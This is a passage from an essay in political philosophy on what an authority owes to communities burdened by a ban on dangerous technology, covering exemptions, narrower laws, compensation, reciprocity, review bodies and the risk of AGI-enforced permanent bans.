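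The second part of the pattern is easy to defend, but the first is more doubtful. A secular transhumanist may want eternal life as much as any Raelian. If Congress banned a harmless technology that both needed, the Raelian could seek an exemption under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, but the transhumanist could not.

The First Amendment protects the free exercise of religion and does not mention other ways of life. This explains American judges' decisions, but not why a constitution should distinguish religion from other ways of life. The practical reason given in *Yoder* is that an orderly society cannot let everyone set their own standards in matters where it has important interests. A court that protected every deeply felt project would have to judge thousands of them. But religions are numerous too, and courts already assess whether religious beliefs are sincere.

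American law has not always distinguished so sharply between religious and secular convictions. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court excused a man from military service although his objection to war was moral rather than religious in the usual sense. The plurality reasoned that he held it as strongly as other people hold religious beliefs. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part in *Yoder*, thought the Court should have kept that broader view.

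British employment law protects some non-religious beliefs as well as religious ones. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, claimed that it had dismissed him because he believed people must act urgently against climate change. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that such a belief could have the same protection as a religion. The belief had to be sincere, more than an opinion based on present information, and about a weighty aspect of human life. It also had to be serious, coherent, worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and other people's fundamental rights.

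Many transhumanists could probably meet these conditions. An accelerationist who would be content for machines to replace humanity might fail the last one, which is similar to the philosophers' requirement that a conception of the good be permissible. But *Grainger* protects people against discrimination at work, such as being fired for their beliefs. It does not exempt them from the criminal law, so it would not help a transhumanist who wanted to keep a forbidden organism.

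The tribunal's approach seems fairer than a rule that protects only religion, as the example of Jonah and his transhumanist colleague suggests. A legislature might still have good reasons to protect only religion, such as how often governments have persecuted religions.

These decisions do not settle whether a technology ban wrongs the communities it burdens. Bingham thought it would subvert democracy if the hunters won in court what they had lost in Parliament on a question of moral and political judgment. He was deciding whether Parliament was entitled to pass the Hunting Act, and a legislature can be entitled to pass an unfair law. Under *Smith*, an American court might uphold a ban on mirror cells that rested on fairly weak evidence. If the same ban burdened a religious group and the government argued its case badly, a court might grant the group an exemption under the Religious Freedom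 Restoration Act, even if the danger was real.

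## What is owed to the communities that lose most

Suppose the authority has shown that the technology could kill great numbers of outsiders and that nothing short of a ban would be safe, and the ban is now in force. The authority may still owe something to the technology-centered communities, even if it had a right to stop them. One might overlook this by assuming that the authority either had that right and owes them nothing, or lacked it and should lift the ban.

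In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls this dilemma "too short" because someone may have a right to forbid an action only on condition that they make up for some of the loss. Similarly, a city may be right to dig up a garden to reach a burst water main and still owe the gardener new plants. The burdened communities can therefore accept the ban and still ask for an exemption, a narrower law, help with a safer substitute, compensation, or a say in how long the ban lasts.

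### Exemptions and exits

When Congress let members of Indian tribes use peyote, outsiders gave up almost nothing, because the users took nearly all the risk. A Sikh who rides a motorcycle in a turban instead of a helmet also endangers mainly himself. These laws still achieve most of their purpose when a few people are exempt. But a law against releasing a lethal organism fails if even one exempt laboratory releases one.

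In the fifty-year example, the ban cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Suppose the authority exempts the accelerationists, and their work raises the risk to 0.6 percent. The chance of surviving fifty years falls from 0.951 to 0.740, and the farmers' score falls with it. The accelerationists' score rises from 0.095 to 0.740, above the 0.605 they had with no ban, because everyone else still obeys the ban. The transhumanists drop from 0.476 to 0.370, and the researchers from 0.666 to 0.518. The exemption therefore leaves the other burdened communities worse off, as well as the farmers. Those communities would have good reason to demand the same treatment, and if everyone received it, the ban would end.

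Exemptions are more feasible when a danger builds up gradually. Nozick describes activities that are each too low in risk to cause alarm but would be frightening in large numbers. He thinks banning all of them would be needlessly strict, but then somebody has to decide which may continue. A common authority could hand out a limited number of permits by lottery, without judging whose aims are more worthwhile. That might work for laboratories that leak small amounts of a toxic chemical, but not for laboratories handling a pathogen that could cause great harm if it escaped even once.

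The right to leave does not help much either. It helps a farmer's daughter who wants to become a geneticist, but when a ban binds every community, dissenters have nowhere to go. If the authority exempted one island for them, the work done there would endanger everyone else unless the sea could contain the danger. The right to leave still has some value for researchers whose community has lost its purpose and who want to start again elsewhere, and the authority could help by paying for the move.

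### Forbidding the dangerous step

A narrower law gives people back part of the activity itself instead of a substitute. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can forbid a use without forbidding a substance. The definitions published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, describe a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Many ordinary industrial products would qualify. But a toxic chemical does not count as a weapon if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

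This rule is called the general purpose criterion. It covers poisons not yet invented, which a list of banned substances would miss, and it does not restrict most chemists. The test of types and quantities makes it harder to lie about purpose, since a laboratory that needs a few grams for an experiment cannot easily explain why it has a warehouse full of the substance.

The treaty is stricter about especially dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a member state may transfer them only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state, and the total may not exceed one tonne at any time. The treaty also provides for a single small-scale facility to produce these chemicals for permitted purposes. A technology ban could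 copy this by licensing one closely guarded laboratory and admitting scientists from every community. A research community would then resume some of its work without an exemption, but it would lose its independence.

The criterion depends heavily on intentions, which makes it a better model for regulating weapons than for preventing accidents. An escaped mirror bacterium would be just as dangerous whether its makers wanted to start a war or to understand the origin of life. An exception for research would therefore allow the organisms the ban is supposed to prevent. The limit on quantities would not help, because even a small number of organisms could multiply. For a technology like this, drafters should copy the treaty's structure but replace the test of purpose with a test of danger. The law could forbid making any mirror-image organism capable of surviving and multiplying outside a laboratory,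 and permit work on mirror-image molecules that cannot do so.

Narrow rules are also harder to enforce. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* warns that people could make such weapons in converted plants, in small laboratories, and even at home. The closer the permitted work comes to the forbidden step, the more inspectors need to see. Some researchers would accept weekly inspections to keep a promising line of work, while others would find them intolerable. The authority could let them choose by allowing laboratories that accept constant inspection to go further than those that refuse it.

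The fifty-year example shows how much good drafting can be worth. The original ban removed 50 percent of the transhumanists' central projects, which left them with a score of 0.476. If a narrower ban removes only 30 percent, their score becomes

(1 − 0.30) × 0.951 = 0.666,

which is higher than the 0.605 they would have with no ban at all. The ban would then no longer set them back by their own standards, although they would still have given up more than the farmers.

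This assumes the narrower ban is just as safe. If the yearly risk rose from 0.1 to 0.2 percent under it, the transhumanists would still score 0.633, but the farmers would fall from 0.951 to 0.905. Above a yearly risk of about 0.29 percent, the transhumanists would do better with no ban. So a narrower law is clearly better when the extra prohibitions did not improve safety, but otherwise it gives one community more freedom by making another less safe.

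The accelerationists would remain far worse off than with no ban, because even a law that forbids only the dangerous step forbids what they aim to do. If careful drafting reduced their lost projects from 90 percent to 70, their score would rise by as much as the transhumanists' did, but only to 0.285, less than half their score without a ban.

### Safer routes to the same ends

An authority that bans one way of extending life could help develop another, perhaps by funding research on aging that does not use the banned technology. This would benefit transhumanists who want to live longer and don't mind how. It would do little for someone who wanted to build a mirror cell, and it might come too late for an eighty-year-old.

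The farmers could object to paying for it, since many of them think a life should have a natural length. Patten discusses a proposal by Rawls that supports their objection. Once a society has achieved a just distribution of income and wealth, some citizens may want public goods that justice does not require. Rawls thinks the government should provide these through a separate "exchange branch", in which each citizen pays in proportion to the benefit she receives. Making other people pay would be like making them reimburse her private expenses. On this view the transhumanists should pay for their own research on aging, but that would do little for people who have just lost the research they were already doing.

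The authority could answer that the farmers would benefit too, because research on aging may lead to treatments for cancer, dementia and heart disease. Farmers also get these diseases, and most want them cured. This shared benefit is a reason to fund the research publicly, like a fire service, but it does not justify spending public money on an attempt to live for a thousand years.

Another answer is to treat all communities evenhandedly. In one of Patten's examples, a town that builds a skateboard park stays neutral by doing its best to provide comparable facilities for people who prefer skating, swimming or squash. The authority could similarly give every community a grant for whatever it cares about most, and the farmers could spend theirs on restoring the soil. Such grants would be neutral, but they would not make up for the ban, because communities that had lost nothing would receive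 as much as those that had lost nearly everything.

To give the transhumanists more than the farmers, the authority needs a reason that applies only to the transhumanists. Patten's theory does not readily provide one, since he sees no general duty to compensate people whose ways of life do worse under just policies. He does accept that a modest subsidy for opera might be defensible, though slightly unfair, if it cost each taxpayer very little and kept opera from vanishing. A similar subsidy could perhaps save transhumanism, but the authority would have to judge transhumanism valuable enough to save, and a neutral authority is supposed to avoid such judgments. A better reason would be that the transhumanists gave something up to make other people safer.

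### What people can ask in return for others' safety

Nozick gives the example of a man with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance whether he would. In a society that depends on cars, the ban seriously disadvantages him, and he has to pay for taxis. Nozick thinks the people whom the ban makes safer should compensate him for the disadvantage. He calls this the principle of compensation.

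Nozick does not want his principle of compensation to cover everybody. If I stop someone from playing Russian roulette on me, I owe him nothing for his lost enjoyment. A factory's neighbors do not owe its owner the profits he loses when they forbid a cheap but very dangerous process. At first Nozick tries to separate these cases from that of the epileptic who is forbidden to drive by asking whether the forbidden activity is a normal part of almost everyone's life, as driving is but Russian roulette is not. But the answer depends on how we describe the activity, because Russian roulette is also a dangerous way of having fun, and the factory owner's process is a dangerous way of earning a living.

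Nozick asks whether a prohibition leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who is barred from using a dangerous process but can still earn a living in other ways has no claim to compensation just because the process was the most profitable. A chemist who must give up mirror cells but can work on mirror-image drugs seems to be in the same position. But Nozick adds that the manufacturer should perhaps be compensated if the process was the only way he could earn a living. He says the same of someone whose only possible enjoyment was playing Russian roulette on another person with a 100,000-chamber gun. He calls both suppositions extravagant, but the second is less so for an accelerationist who has lost 90 percent of what she lives for.

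Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield infers from Nozick's examples that Nozick measures it objectively, without considering what the activity meant to the person who lost it. Handfield describes a woman who loves hunting down people who have violated her rights. When a protection agency takes over that job, she loses the thrill but still has protection, so she does not count as disadvantaged. By this measure, an accelerationist could ask for help finding other work, but not for anything to replace the meaning she found in the old work.

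Handfield also suggests a principle that would help her. An objective standard is fairest when the benefits of a right are easy to replace. A court may make a debtor hand over $100,000 in banknotes, but it may not make her the creditor's slave until she has worked off the debt, at least partly because one banknote is as good as another and very little can replace freedom of movement. A life's work seems closer to freedom of movement than to banknotes. However, Handfield recognizes that a debtor might claim a deep sentimental attachment to her banknotes, and we would still expect her to pay. The authority therefore cannot just take people's word for what is irreplaceable, but it could look for evidence that others would recognize, such as twenty years of training or a village that exists only because of the work.

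Public health officials use a similar principle called reciprocity. INSPQ's *The Principle of Reciprocity* (2014), a Canadian briefing note, quotes Ross Upshur's 2002 formulation that society must help individuals and communities carry out the duties it imposes on them, and compensate them for the income or time they sacrifice. NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016) applies this by having officials consider whether the people burdened by an action will receive help or compensation. Someone who stays at home during an epidemic to protect others might need food, medicine and compensation for lost wages.

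INSPQ also cites a stronger version of the principle. In 1994, Nigel Eastman argued that society has no right to take away mental patients' liberty in order to treat them unless it provides adequate resources for the treatment. On this view, support is a condition of the restriction, much as compensation is for Nozick. An authority that closed a research community's laboratories and let the community go bankrupt would violate this condition, even if it was right to close the laboratories.

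Reciprocity may also make people more willing to comply, as Viens, Bensimon and Upshur argued in 2009. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, about 30,000 people in Toronto went into quarantine voluntarily, and officials needed only 22 detention orders. Nobody can say how much of that compliance was due to the support people received. Still, inspectors cannot be everywhere, and a laboratory that expects help is more likely to tell them what it has been doing than one that expects ruin.

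A ban differs from quarantine in at least two ways. The accelerationists chose their project, whereas a person who may have caught a virus did not choose to be dangerous, so the accelerationists' claim is weaker in that respect. But a ban could last for the rest of their lives, while quarantine usually ends within weeks, and this strengthens their claim.

The farmers might add that they owe nothing for protection they never asked for. INSPQ describes a narrow view of reciprocity, on which we owe a return only for benefits we sought or agreed to, and a broad view, on which we also owe one for benefits we simply received. The philosopher Lawrence Becker defends the broad view because we do not need an idea of reciprocity to explain voluntary agreements. The broad view is more plausible here, since a farmer who would have demanded the ban if she had known about the danger should not owe less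 because the authority acted before she heard of it.

### When money is no substitute

Becker also holds that a return should be fitting, meaning good from the recipient's point of view. INSPQ illustrates this with parents who organize a group of children to walk to school. Well-off parents may not much appreciate free passes to the local swimming pool, but they might like safer crossings along the route. By the same reasoning, the staff of a closed laboratory may care more about equipment for lawful research than about cash, and an aging transhumanist may care most about a place in a medical trial. The authority should ask them what they would value. If the benefit fits, it does not have to match the loss exactly. Becker would make it proportional to people's sacrifice rather than to what others gain from it, so the accelerationists should receive more than the city dwellers even though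 the ban saves lives in both places.

Some losses cannot be fully compensated. If a ban takes away an old woman's last chance of a cure, her neighbors can make her remaining years more comfortable, but this does not make up for the longer life she might have had. Permitting the technology and compensating the people it endangered would have the same fault on a larger scale. Nozick considers paying the estates of people who die from risks that others impose on them. A person could benefit while alive by selling the right to this payment to a company, but Nozick concedes that the scheme would not fully compensate the actual victims. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Compensation is therefore inadequate for some people under a ban, but it would be impossible for anyone if the authority failed to pass a ban that was needed to prevent such a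 catastrophe.

The authority can always acknowledge that, for the safety of other people, these communities gave up something that mattered greatly to them. This costs no money and does not require anyone to agree that the lost work was good. But it would be an insult if the authority offered it in place of a narrower law or money that would have helped.

A more troubling objection is that compensation rewards dangerous aims. If communities are paid to abandon deadly research, someone will start such research in order to be paid to abandon it. Nozick's discussion of blackmail partly answers this objection. Suppose a neighbor announces that he will put up a hideous building, which he does not want, so that you will pay him not to. Paying him leaves you no better off than if he had never existed. Nozick would let people charge only for what they really give up. The accelerationists therefore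 could not charge whatever the farmers would pay to stay alive, which might be everything the farmers own. And as Handfield reads Nozick, we owe nothing to a person who threatens to play Russian roulette on us solely in order to be paid not to.

Sincere people are harder to deal with, because it seems odd that the farmers should pay their neighbors to stop endangering them. It seems less odd if the neighbors took up their work before anyone knew it was dangerous, since they are then more like the epileptic, who did nothing wrong, than like the man with the revolver. The authority could set a date after which the danger was public knowledge, and compensate people only for commitments they made before then. It could also provide compensation that is useless to a fraud, such as retraining or equipment for lawful research.

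Nozick sees a further advantage in making the protected people pay. If a ban would benefit them less than it would hurt the people it restricts, they will be unable or unwilling to pay enough compensation, and the ban will not go ahead. A majority that has to pay for its bans also has a reason not to ban things out of mere distaste. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as on danger. Poor farmers living beside a rich laboratory might not be able to afford the compensation, and it would be outrageous to leave them unprotected. The authority should therefore pay from general taxes, which preserves Nozick's useful idea that the cost of a ban ought to appear in the majority's own budget.

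### Expiry dates, review and a voice

A ban that was justified when it passed may stop being justified as scientists learn more, so the communities it burdens can fairly ask for assurance that somebody will notice. The strongest assurance is an expiry date, after which the ban lapses unless the authority renews it. This forces the ban's supporters to make their case again with current evidence. But the ban could also lapse because the legislature was busy or deadlocked, and one year without it might be enough for a disaster. For a technology that could kill millions, it seems safer to keep the ban in force by default and require a public review at fixed intervals.

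An authority that promises only to reconsider a ban has promised very little. It should state what evidence would lead it to lift the ban, such as a demonstrated way to make the organism unable to live outside a dish. The ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence has stated conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but they are vague. If the conditions are specific, the burdened communities can work on meeting them. The authority would have to permit that work, and perhaps fund it.

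The communities can also ask for seats on the reviewing body. They know the science and can recognize a prohibition that does nothing for safety. They also know what they lose under the ban, which the farmers may sincerely underestimate. NCCHPP summarizes a principle of transparency, also from Upshur, which concerns whether all stakeholders took part in the decision. INSPQ describes listening to people as itself a form of reciprocity.

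The usual objection is capture, in which the people an agency is supposed to restrain come to control it. The danger is real here because the burdened communities have far more at stake than anyone else. The accelerationists would attend every meeting, while most farmers would lose interest after the first. The communities would also supply many of the experts. And they might need to win only once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each review carries a 2 percent chance of lifting a necessary ban by mistake. With a review every five years, the chance of at least one such mistake over fifty years is

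1 − 0.98¹⁰,

or about 18 percent. With a review every ten years, it is about 10 percent. If someone released the organism before the next review, the authority could not correct its mistake by restoring the ban.

Capture can also favor keeping a ban. Inspectors may come to depend on the ban for their careers, and companies that sell a permitted substitute may want to keep the original illegal. A review body with no members from the burdened communities would have nobody with a strong reason to resist these pressures.

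A sensible compromise is to give the burdened communities seats on the body that reviews the ban, but not a majority or a veto. They could submit evidence, see the evidence against them, and require a written answer to their arguments. Scientists with no stake in either outcome could judge the danger, and representatives of all the communities could decide how much danger to accept. The body could narrow the ban by an ordinary majority but would need a larger one to lift it. The accelerationists might still never get what they want, but they would have heard the arguments against them and had a chance to answer.

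### When a ban might never end

A permanent ban may end a community, whereas a temporary one postpones what the community lives for. Researchers who expect to return to their work in ten years can keep up their skills and train students, but if they know they will never return, they have nothing to train students for. For the eighty-year-old transhumanist, even a ten-year ban is probably permanent. A permanent ban is also much harder to justify. The authority would have to show that nobody could ever make the technology safe, which it has no way of knowing, while for a temporary ban it only has to show that nobody can do so now.

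In the past, even laws declared eternal depended on people to enforce them, and people change their minds and die. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this safeguard. According to the paper, AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of a wide variety of values and build institutions that would very probably pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If an authority gave such an institution a list of technologies to ban, the bans might remain in force after all the reasons for them were gone.

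This claim is only about what would be possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, goes further and lists AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely lasting effects. In a forum post about the paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill says he is not very confident that these developments will occur, but thinks them likely enough to be worth steering. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. For example, an authority might gain surveillance powers to enforce a ten-year ban, then use them to weaken those who would have opposed renewing it.

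The communities that lose most have a stronger complaint against a ban that might become irreversible than against the same ban with a real prospect of review. They can accept that their neighbors' safety comes first today without accepting that today's officials have the right to decide the question for all future generations.

But the farmers can make a similar complaint about the technology. MacAskill's list of developments with lasting effects also includes the first immortal beings, the widespread design of new beings, and the ability to modify oneself in significant and lasting ways, all of which transhumanists hope for. If these too would be hard to reverse, lifting the ban could settle the future as firmly as making the ban permanent. A truly temporary ban leaves both possibilities open, and Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as a way to keep options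 open.

The authority can make such a commitment more credible by treating the ban and its enforcement separately. The ban should not lapse by accident, but the special powers used to enforce it can be set to expire. If an automated system inspects laboratories, its permission could expire every few years unless the communities' representatives renew it. If they refuse, human inspectors would take over. The authority might reasonably want to protect people from mass death for as long as there are people, but it has no comparable reason to fix the list of forbidden technologies for that long, or to build an enforcer that nobody can dismiss.
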